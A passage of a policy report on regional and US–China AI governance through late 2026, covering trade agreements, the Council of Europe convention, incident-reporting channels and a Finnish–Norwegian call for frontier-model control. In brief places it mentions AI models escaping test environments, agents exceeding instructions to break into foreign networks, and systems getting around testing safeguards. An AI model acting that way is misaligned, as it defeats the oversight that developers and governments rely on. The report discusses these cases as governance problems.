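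The ASEAN guide recommends telling people when AI affects a decision about them, but a bank that ignored this would break no ASEAN rule. Governments that want a legal duty have to create it themselves, as Vietnam did when it passed an AI law in December 2025. Some accounts exaggerate the guide's force. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), for example, says that ASEAN "mandates disclosure at the point of impact".

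The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is ASEAN's binding text. Talks began in September 2023 and ended in Manila in late May 2026 (Abu Hassan, 2026, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*). Ministers signed DEFA there on 14 November. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*).

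Singapore's trade ministry expects DEFA to take effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027, and *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives the same interval. The date could slip because the member countries still have to ratify the agreement, according to *How ASEAN Is Testing the Concept of Digital Multilateralism* (2026), from Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI). ASEAN's previous agreement on electronic commerce, signed in January 2019, did not take effect until December 2021.

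Reports on the finished DEFA describe a more modest agreement than the ITU predicted in 2025. The ITU wrote that DEFA would go further than any earlier trade pact by obliging its members to allow trusted data flows, share AI testbeds and apply the same safeguards to "high-impact" models. It was relying partly on commentary from the World Economic Forum, and negotiations had about a year left.

| Subject | The ITU's account in 2025 | Reports on the finished agreement in 2026 |
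|---|---|---|
| Members | All ten | Eleven, since Timor-Leste joined ASEAN in October 2025 |
| Data flows | Required across the region | Common rules, but countries that are ready may open particular sectors first |
| AI testbeds | Required | No mention; the likely first projects are payments, business identities and trade documents |
| Safeguards for "high-impact" models | Common to all members | AI listed among the subjects, with no mention of these safeguards |

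The 2018 trans-Pacific trade agreement already required its parties to let data cross borders, so DEFA is not the first to do so. The testbeds and safeguards would be new, but only the treaty's text can show whether it requires them. If it only encourages cooperation on AI, it would be closer to the brief AI article in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement than to the ITU's description.

DEFA also covers source code protection, according to *ASEAN member states conclude negotiations on landmark Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, a summary by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The effect of this protection on AI safety would depend on the exceptions, as with similar clauses in other trade agreements.

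### Why Southeast Asian states signed, and who could join

The shared interest behind DEFA is mainly commercial. Rahmat Lim & Partners cite studies projecting that the agreement could double the region's digital economy to US$2 trillion by 2030. Google, Temasek and Bain & Company put the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and expect it to pass US$1 trillion by 2035. Reaching US$2 trillion by 2030 from that 2026 figure would take growth of about 53 percent a year. The two projections may define the digital economy differently, but governments signed without a reliable estimate of what they would gain.

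The gains will also reach some countries before others. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, acknowledged that ASEAN's members differ widely in infrastructure, regulation and business readiness. The agreement therefore lets some countries begin a project while others join later. Gan's example was data flows in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

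Eleven countries form 55 pairs. If five opened their health data to one another, the project would connect ten pairs, or 18 percent. Adding three more countries would raise that to 28 pairs, or 51 percent. This approach applies the plan for coalitions that expand in concentric circles within one treaty. Slower members have an advantage over outsiders because they have already helped to write the general rules and accepted them. But unless governments set deadlines, a member that expects little benefit could stay out of the projects indefinitely.

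DEFA will replace the 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, which tied for the lowest score in Khorana and Mahate's ranking of sixteen trade agreements. The new agreement mostly deepens cooperation among the same states. The only new country is Timor-Leste, which had to join ASEAN first.

A better argument that smaller agreements led to DEFA is that Singapore had already made digital agreements with Chile and New Zealand, Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea before the talks began. VCCI compares DEFA with two of these and notes that they cover much the same subjects. Singapore's negotiators therefore had tested clauses to offer their neighbours. However, several ASEAN states had also accepted digital rules in larger Pacific trade agreements, and the wording could equally have come from those. Clauses that appear in DEFA and in Singapore's earlier digital agreements, but not in the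 larger trade agreements, would be much stronger evidence.

### Europe: a treaty open to other continents

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, but its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Australia, as Irish Tech News reported. The Council adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

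Parties to the convention must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. The convention's principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People seriously affected by an AI system must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to challenge the system's use. Governments must also ensure that risks are assessed and reduced throughout a system's life, require testing before first use where appropriate, and consider whether to ban certain uses. The convention sets no technical standard, so two countries could meet these duties with very different tests.

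The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". This option was a compromise, because the United States and some other non-members had resisted automatic coverage of private companies.

The three declarations so far show how much discretion the option allows. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will also apply them, by enforcing its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any.

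The convention fully covers a city's use of AI software to decide who gets social housing. If a private landlord uses the same software to choose tenants, the rules depend on the country's declaration. An intelligence agency can use the software under the national security exemption but is still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not apply if an army uses the software for national defence.

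Another exemption matters more for frontier models. The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore largely not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it inside its own laboratory. The convention protects people from harmful uses of AI but would do little to regulate the development of the most advanced systems.

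### Signatures, ratifications and the date of entry into force

A state that signs the convention shows that it intends to join, but it formally consents to be bound only when it ratifies. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then does so on the first day of the month after three further months have passed.

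| Group | Negotiated | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states | 46 | 15 | 1 |
| Other states | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and was the first Council of Europe member state to ratify. The Council of Europe listed no further action on the convention in November. It needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. The earliest it can take effect is 1 April 2027, if all three come before the end of December.

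Secondary accounts have misreported the convention's status. A 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention would enter into force that November, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others. No signatory had ratified it at that time. The ITU's statement that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had "endorsed" the convention was true only in the sense that they had signed it. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes the EU as "now formally party", but the convention binds no party until it enters into force.

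The count of 15 signatures from 46 members understates support, because the EU acts for its member states on matters within its powers and none of them has signed separately. Of the 19 members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. The lack of ratifications is a more serious problem, especially among countries with large AI companies. Negotiators weakened the rules on private companies partly to win over the United States, which signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify because the current administration is hostile to global AI governance.

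The EU's ratification is also less significant than the bloc's size suggests. Other countries don't have to adopt the AI Act, although Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, welcomed the signing with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", as Eunews reported. The EU will meet its obligations concerning companies mainly through a law it already had. Ratification by a country that had to write new protections would be stronger evidence of the convention's influence.

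### Can a European treaty spread by accession?

For now, the convention is less open than its supporters imply. The eleven outside states that negotiated it can sign at any time, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have done so. Any other state, such as Kenya or Singapore, can join only after the treaty is in force and the parties unanimously agree to invite it.

The Council's Convention on Cybercrime shows that accession can work. About 80 states now belong to it, and Papua New Guinea, Seychelles and Kazakhstan acceded in 2026, according to Council of Europe notices. It opened for signature in November 2001 under the same five-ratification rule as the AI convention and took effect in July 2004, about two years and seven months later. The AI convention would match that pace if it took effect in April 2027, so its slow start is not yet a sign of failure.

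The cybercrime convention, however, offers a more practical benefit than the AI convention. Its members help one another obtain electronic evidence, so police have an immediate reason to want their government to join. Members of the AI convention take part in meetings of the parties and exchange some information, but a government can protect its citizens from harmful AI without joining.

The cybercrime convention did not become a universal treaty. Russia never joined it and instead led a campaign for a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Many of the UN treaty's offences and investigative powers come from the European convention, but it did not replace that convention. The AI convention could likewise shape a global treaty and remain in place alongside it, if states that distrust a European forum still find parts of its text useful.

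### Africa: a continental strategy and national plans

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy covers the most countries of the three cases and has the least legal force. The Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the 55 member states, endorsed it in July 2024. The strategy recommends that governments use AI for development, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate across borders. It runs from 2025 to 2030 and begins with national strategies and institutions.

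According to the ITU, the African Union's continental AI strategy sets benchmarks on data sovereignty, digital infrastructure and ethical use. These benchmarks are not legally binding, and no continental body can penalise a government that misses them, so their influence depends on whether governments write them into national policy. The ITU reports that by April 2025, technical assistance from the African Union had enabled 22 member states to begin drafting strategies aligned with the continental one.

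Those 22 states are 40 percent of the membership, a fast start for a text less than a year old. But a state that has begun a draft may still be far from adopting a strategy, and some African governments acted before the continental text existed. Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018, Egypt in 2021 and Rwanda in 2023. To show that the continental text changed national policy, researchers would have to compare drafts from before and after July 2024 and check whether the later ones use its definitions and recommendations.

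Anyone assessing the continental strategy's influence on national strategies would also have to consider the influence of funders. The ITU credits the African Union's assistance but does not say who paid for it. The continental strategy leaves governments and the Union to find money from public budgets, investors and development partners. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported work on AI policy in Rwanda, Ghana and Kenya. If the same agency and its consultants help several governments, those governments' strategies may resemble one another even where officials paid little attention to the continental text.

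At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders proposed a much larger sum: an Africa AI Fund of US$60 billion, roughly a hundred times the African Union's yearly budget. This total is a target for combined public, private and philanthropic money, not a commitment from any treasury. Without funding for computers, electricity and trained staff, a government that adopts the recommended strategy could still be unable to test a model.

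A binding African text would take longer. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo in 2014. It needed only 15 ratifications to take effect but did not get them until 2023. African leaders adopted a protocol on digital trade in 2024, which may be a quicker route to common rules on data because it offers access to a larger market. It also needs ratification and regulators who can enforce it.

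### Agreements between regions

In May 2025, ASEAN, China and the six Arab states of the Gulf Cooperation Council met in Kuala Lumpur. According to the ITU, they agreed to develop a joint framework for cooperation on data security, along with shared skills programmes. The statement covered 17 states, including ASEAN's ten members at the time, but did not commit them to common rules.

Their interests fit together reasonably well, because Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, Chinese companies sell the equipment, and Southeast Asian countries offer growing markets. The group could also copy the Global Data Security Initiative, which China launched in 2020. China agreed versions of it with the League of Arab States in 2021 and five Central Asian countries in 2022. If the Kuala Lumpur framework repeats the initiative's clauses, it will be evidence that Chinese rules are spreading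 from region to region. That could make a later agreement with the EU harder, because the initiative emphasises state control over data, while European law gives individuals enforceable rights.

In December 2024, the EU formed an interregional partnership with the Smart Africa Alliance, a group of about 40 African governments. The partnership is part of Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme, and combines secure digital networks with an "African-owned" data governance project. Providing money alongside rules may help governments that could not otherwise afford to apply them. It also gives the EU a chance to shape African data law before those countries can negotiate on equal terms. The project would be more fully African-owned if African regulators wrote the rules and could refuse a European proposal without losing the network.

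Neither partnership has yet linked safety testing between the two regions. Both currently focus on data security, skills and infrastructure, which are politically easier to agree on than limits on AI models. This work could still support later safety efforts, because foreign institutes will not trust a country with sensitive test data until its networks are secure.

### Do regional texts give smaller states a stronger voice?

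Turbov argues that regional bodies that host talks can set agendas and influence which terms later negotiators treat as normal, a form of power that comparisons of American and Chinese technology overlook. ASEAN has agreed to work on interoperable standards with the United States, engage with China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build practical skills with India, without taking sides. In a 2022 declaration, the African Union demanded that Africans set out their own ethics, policies and accountability rules for AI. By 2024, it was calling for global mechanisms that "reflect the perspectives of the Global South".

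Some good evidence supports this view. The G20 made the African Union a permanent member in 2023, so African states that could never have won a seat alone now share one. The Union's members also have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, and ASEAN's have 11, together about a third. Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification counts as much as Britain's would towards bringing the Council of Europe's AI convention into force.

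Countries and regional organizations can have a seat or a vote in negotiations without changing the text. The African Union and the Group of 77 make similar demands for the inclusion of developing countries, so when a UN document contains those demands, it is unclear what the African Union achieved. In the European negotiations, formal equality among members did not prevent a concession on private companies that suited the United States, a non-member. ASEAN's separate understandings with the United States and China keep its options open but don't bring those two governments closer to a common agreement.

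Regional bodies can also take a clear position only where their members agree. ASEAN decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto and favours wording that the least willing government can accept, so it was predictable that its guide would be voluntary. The African strategy avoided this problem by letting each state decide how much to adopt, but a joint position is less persuasive when foreign governments know that the states behind it have no duty to follow it.

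Uneven capacity also means that the best-equipped member may end up speaking for the rest. Singapore is the only ASEAN state in the network of AI safety institutes, and Kenya is the only African one. Singapore's expertise gave its neighbours a guide they could use immediately, probably better than most could have written alone. But Singapore gains more from free data flows than a poorer country whose companies sell little abroad. Other governments could better judge whether to agree with the Singaporean and Kenyan institutes if they seconded staff there.

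Negotiating jointly probably helps a region most when it has something to withhold, such as votes, data or access to its market. African governments could insist on computing time in return for language data, and ASEAN could require foreign companies to test models in Southeast Asian languages before selling them in member countries. Neither region has comparable leverage over the training of frontier models, which takes place mostly in the United States and China, so they can ask for limits on it but have little to offer in exchange.

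The UN's 2027 talks on AI will be a fairer test of regional influence. Convincing evidence would be a specific proposal that first appeared in a regional text, was missing from the major powers' drafts and ended up in the "common understandings" that governments negotiate in New York. ASEAN will have a capable negotiator in Singapore, which becomes its chair that year, but DEFA is not due to take effect until nine days after the New York meeting ends.

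## US–China agreements and the search for shared interests

Companies in the United States and China train most frontier models, so a limit on training would achieve little unless both governments accepted it. The two governments are rivals, and each fears that cooperation will help the other catch up or pull ahead. Even so, between November 2024 and November 2026 they agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI risks and promised a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. None of these understandings is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

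### How analysts look for common ground

In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 government and corporate documents, read in their original languages, to infer where the United States and China might be willing to cooperate. They sorted the contents with categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and looked for overlap in the risks each side described and in its approach to governing them. Several subjects showed strong or moderate overlap, including algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems and the need to involve many kinds of organisations in governance.

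Reading the originals was a sensible precaution because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translation can falsely suggest agreement or hide it. But a shared concern is not always a reason to cooperate. Both governments want reliable software in hospitals, and each can set its own standards without the other's help, whereas neither can prevent an accidental war alone. A comparison of documents could find overlap on both subjects without showing that only preventing war requires cooperation.

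Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined the dangers of cooperation in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, using US–China cooperation in AI as a case study. They considered why rivals have worked together on strategic technologies in the past, then asked whether joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

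Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computation went into training it. Research on them could be especially valuable between rivals. In arms control, Coe and Vaynman identified the problem that thorough inspections expose secrets. A verification method that reveals less about the AI system would ease that problem. Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a developer takes after a model escapes from a test environment. The conclusions rest mostly on reasoning about each area, so an official more worried about leaks could reasonably reject them.

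Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, reviewed the two countries' policies and the history of their talks. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. They offered four options:

- an official dialogue on military uses of AI
- a summit between the leaders with AI high on the agenda
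- more technical experts in unofficial dialogues, some of which serving officials also attend
- work with Britain and Japan, in case cooperation with China proved impossible

They also proposed a key role for the national laboratories, including a centre at Sandia, so they have some institutional interest in the third option.

The studies point to different agendas because they use different criteria. Transparency ranks high when researchers count the concerns both countries share, and verification when they look for work that is safe to do with a rival. Camp and Bachman put military AI first largely because the two governments had already reached some agreement on it.

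### Why some topics suit rivals better

A topic is promising for US–China cooperation if both countries gain from it, if working on it reveals little that would make the rival's AI more capable, and if each can check whether the other keeps its word. Suppose joint research on dangerous AI abilities would make each country safer by 4 points but also give the less advanced one 3 points of capability. Suppose also that an agreed procedure for reporting accidents would make each country safer by only 2 points but give the less advanced one 0.5 points of capability.

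If the more advanced government counts each point of capability its rival gains as a loss of 2, the research is worth 4 − (2 × 3) = −2 to it. The procedure is worth 2 − (2 × 0.5) = 1, so the government prefers it even though it does half as much for safety. If relations improved and the government counted each point as a loss of only 0.5, it would prefer the research, which would be worth 2.5 to the procedure's 1.75. Whether a topic is suitable therefore depends on the state of relations as well as on the topic.

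Monitoring compliance matters only when a government could gain by cheating. For example, if a government would gain 2 points by secretly breaking a promise and lose 5 if exposed, it should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of exposure exceeds 40 percent.

| Subject | Would both sides gain? | Could capability leak? | Could each side see the other comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Yes, from a lower risk of accidental war | No | Hardly, because command systems are secret |
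| Regular dialogue | Yes, if it prevents misunderstandings | Little | Attendance is visible, candour is not |
| Incident warnings | Yes, from more time to respond | Some, because a report can reveal a weakness | Only for incidents that the other side notices |
| Exchange of testing methods | Yes | Some, if a method shows how to get more out of a model | Partly, by repeating the tests |
| Limits on training | Yes, if both comply | Little from the limits, perhaps much from inspections | Not reliably with current methods |

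The two governments have announced or planned something on every subject except the last. They have been willing to accept promises they cannot check, as long as they have to give up and disclose little.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Camp and Bachman call the results modest. The most significant came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where the two presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House.

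This promise was easy to make because both countries would suffer if a faulty system started a nuclear war, and neither had to hand over technology or admit inspectors. Neither side can verify the other's compliance, but most leaders would want to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves anyway. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, Perimeter, for that reason.

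The wording is also narrow. Camp and Bachman describe the statement as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar signals and generate a warning that missiles were probably on their way. The president would formally make the decision, but would have only a few minutes and little chance of checking the warning.

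The nuclear statement is one of the few US–China understandings on AI that fit a wider pattern. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. After Lima, Russia was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not endorsed human control in some form. Allies made the commitment before a rival did, which supports the idea of coalitions that expand outwards. But Beijing had its own reasons to want the same thing, so the sequence doesn't show that the allied text persuaded China.

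### The dialogue and the two official texts

When Camp and Bachman wrote in April 2025, the Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks. Trump and Xi revived them in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson as saying that the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together to improve AI governance.

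Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session that September during a round of trade consultations in the United States. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, giving responsibility for AI to the trade negotiators has a practical advantage, because they meet often and have a relatively stable relationship, but is likely to tilt the talks towards trade-related matters such as export controls. A dispute about tariffs or minerals could also stop a discussion of AI accidents, much as the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain over food standards and other trade disputes.

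Trump played down the prospects during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same. The visit still produced two commitments on AI. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

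| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
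| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text doesn't use the term. The difference could cause misunderstandings because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. An official who read "SI incidents" in that sense could decide that a break-in by an ordinary coding agent did not qualify, while a Chinese official reading "AI incidents" would expect a warning.

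The texts otherwise match closely enough to show that negotiators had agreed on their substance. The Chinese text also reports that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but does not link it to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

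### What an incident channel needs

A channel for reporting AI incidents can fail even if both governments want it to work. Officials need to know what to report, whom to tell and how quickly, and the government receiving a report needs some way to check it. Few details of these procedures are public.

| Requirement | What the governments would have to settle | What was public by mid-November 2026 |
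|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Which systems, how much harm, and whether misuse and near misses count | "Serious" incidents involving the sender's models; no threshold |
| Contact points | Which office answers, at what hours and with what authority | Nothing |
| Time limit | How many hours, and counted from which event | Warnings should be prompt; no number of hours |
| Way to check a report | What evidence comes with it and what questions the receiver may ask | Nothing |

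The few details come from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who led the American side in setting up the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled more in private, and they have good reason to keep telephone numbers and technical procedures secret. But developers need a definition of which events count so they can report the right ones to their own governments.

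The Hugging Face breach showed that even friendly authorities differ over which incidents companies must report. Such a difference could be dangerous between the United States and China. If an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese university's network, the company may see a minor testing error while Chinese officials see an attack. A useful definition of a reportable incident would therefore include any case in which an agent enters the other country's systems without permission, however little damage it does.

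A contact point also needs someone who will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing refused in protest. The same could happen after an AI incident if only senior politicians used the channel. Technical staff who exchanged routine test messages would be more likely to keep talking, though they would need authority to confirm facts without waiting for a minister's approval.

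The time limit has to cover the whole path of a warning, which usually starts inside a company. Suppose a developer needs a day to recognise an incident and another to tell its government, which then takes a day to approve the message. The foreign government gets the warning after 72 hours. Giving the first government 24 hours after learning of the incident would not shorten this, because the limit would start only after the first two days. A shorter limit brings more mistaken reports, so it would make sense to send a brief first notice and correct it later.

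Checking reports is the hardest requirement, because a government has a motive to describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Suppose that agents from one country break into the other's power companies 100 times. In 5 cases the agent exceeded its instructions, and in 95 someone sent it on purpose. If the first government reports all 5 accidents but also passes off a tenth of the attacks as accidents, it sends 14.5 accident reports on average, of which about 34 percent are true. The other government would be right to distrust the channel. If a check exposed four out of five false reports, about 72 percent of the remaining reports would be true.

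Such a check could be done without access to the model. The reporting government could supply a log of the times and network addresses of the agent's actions, and the other government could compare it with its own records. However, a log is weak evidence of intent, and it may show an adversary which defences failed. The two governments could start with incidents that both can already see, where a log reveals less. If an accident stayed inside one country's laboratory, the other country would have to trust the report, if it received one at all.

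### The talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the rivalry to continue. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

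The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". This is Xi's position, not a joint decision. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

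American accounts went further. Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase therefore expresses a shared view that some protection is desirable, with no list of measures, no deadline and no one responsible for writing them. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the phrase. Trump's position has still changed since September, when he wanted to leave matters as they were.

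The next day, Bessent reported a more specific understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should start "without a human being involved".

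These versions would have very different effects. The US and Chinese navies both have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule on "any" decision would forbid that, so the narrower versions are more likely to reflect what the leaders discussed. But those versions leave "major" undefined and require only that a person be involved, which is weaker than the control promised for nuclear weapons in 2024. For example, an officer who must approve 300 targets in a five-hour shift is involved in every strike but has an average of one minute to consider each.

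More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xi's call for human control is compatible with the understanding, but Xinhua did not mention military decisions. Until China confirms the point or the two governments publish a text, it is safest to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation. The nuclear statement had a firmer basis because it put one short commitment in writing.

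It is also uncertain whether the AI Dialogue met in November, as promised in the September texts. The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, the officials who attended or any exchange of testing methods, and neither government seems to have published a record of a session by early December. The leaders' conversation might have been meant to count as the next exchange, but a few minutes at a summit would not have been enough for the work Bessent had described.

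### Two powers and everyone else

Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. The outcome fits that forecast. There are two opposing views on whether such narrow deals could lead to wider ones.

On one view, the United States and China have to reach an agreement first. If the United States trained half of all frontier models and China a third, a treaty that every other country joined would cover only a sixth of them. Neither country would accept limits that did not also bind the other, and smaller states would have little reason to negotiate terms that both might ignore. Kerry and colleagues make this case for military AI, where it is stronger than for test methods, on which friendly governments have made progress without China.

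Those who take the opposing view focus on who could be harmed. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the two countries, and they would have no say in what counts as a serious incident or an acceptable risk. The September texts give other states no role. If an agent from an American or Chinese laboratory disabled hospitals in Kenya, the channel would not require anyone to tell the Kenyan government. The two powers might also cite safety as a reason to keep advanced models to themselves, much as the nuclear powers kept their weapons while asking other states to renounce them.

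Both arguments have merit, but the United States and China could not impose every kind of agreement on their own. A limit on computing power, for example, would depend on Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips, and on the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking machines. Those governments could demand a say in the agreement before enforcing it. States without such leverage would have to rely on the UN, where their numbers give them influence.

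The two governments disagree about whether the UN should have that role. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed strong regulation of AI and said he would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeal for human control. Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development. The White House science adviser has expressed a similar view at the Security Council.

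China has long preferred the UN as the venue for AI governance. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, although China has since also promoted a new organisation of its own. China prefers the UN partly on principle and partly because developing countries, many of which share its objections to export controls, hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. Supporting the UN also places few constraints on China as long as the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding.

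The disagreement has not always prevented joint action. In 2024, each government co-sponsored the other's AI resolution in the UN General Assembly. The current American position makes a repeat less likely, and it also means success in the bilateral dialogue would not automatically carry over to the UN. Washington may be cooperating with Beijing because a bilateral deal avoids global rules.

There would be less resistance to adopting technical material. Singapore's proposed pilot for reporting AI failures would begin with shared categories of incident, and the US–China channel needs them too. If the two governments published their categories, the pilot could use them without either government having to accept a global regulator. Other states could also suggest changes before the categories became the default standard.

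## Coalitions and rival organisations

While the United States and China negotiated with each other, they and other governments also formed groups. Finland and Norway led an appeal for control of frontier models, and France gathered nine states and nine companies behind a declaration on safety. China founded an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, and the United States enlarged a coalition on AI supply chains. All four are plurilateral, and none includes both China and the United States.

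### Two declarations on safety

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. The leaders make three demands:

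1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

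The third demand makes the Call unusual among small agreements on AI, because its founders name a wider body as a goal. The Call is a political statement with no secretariat, budget or legal duties. Joining is simple, since it "remains open for endorsement from leaders of other countries".

The official list of 21 September has 22 names: the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reported 22 countries, probably by counting names. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, which could reflect a late endorsement or Finland's two signatures.

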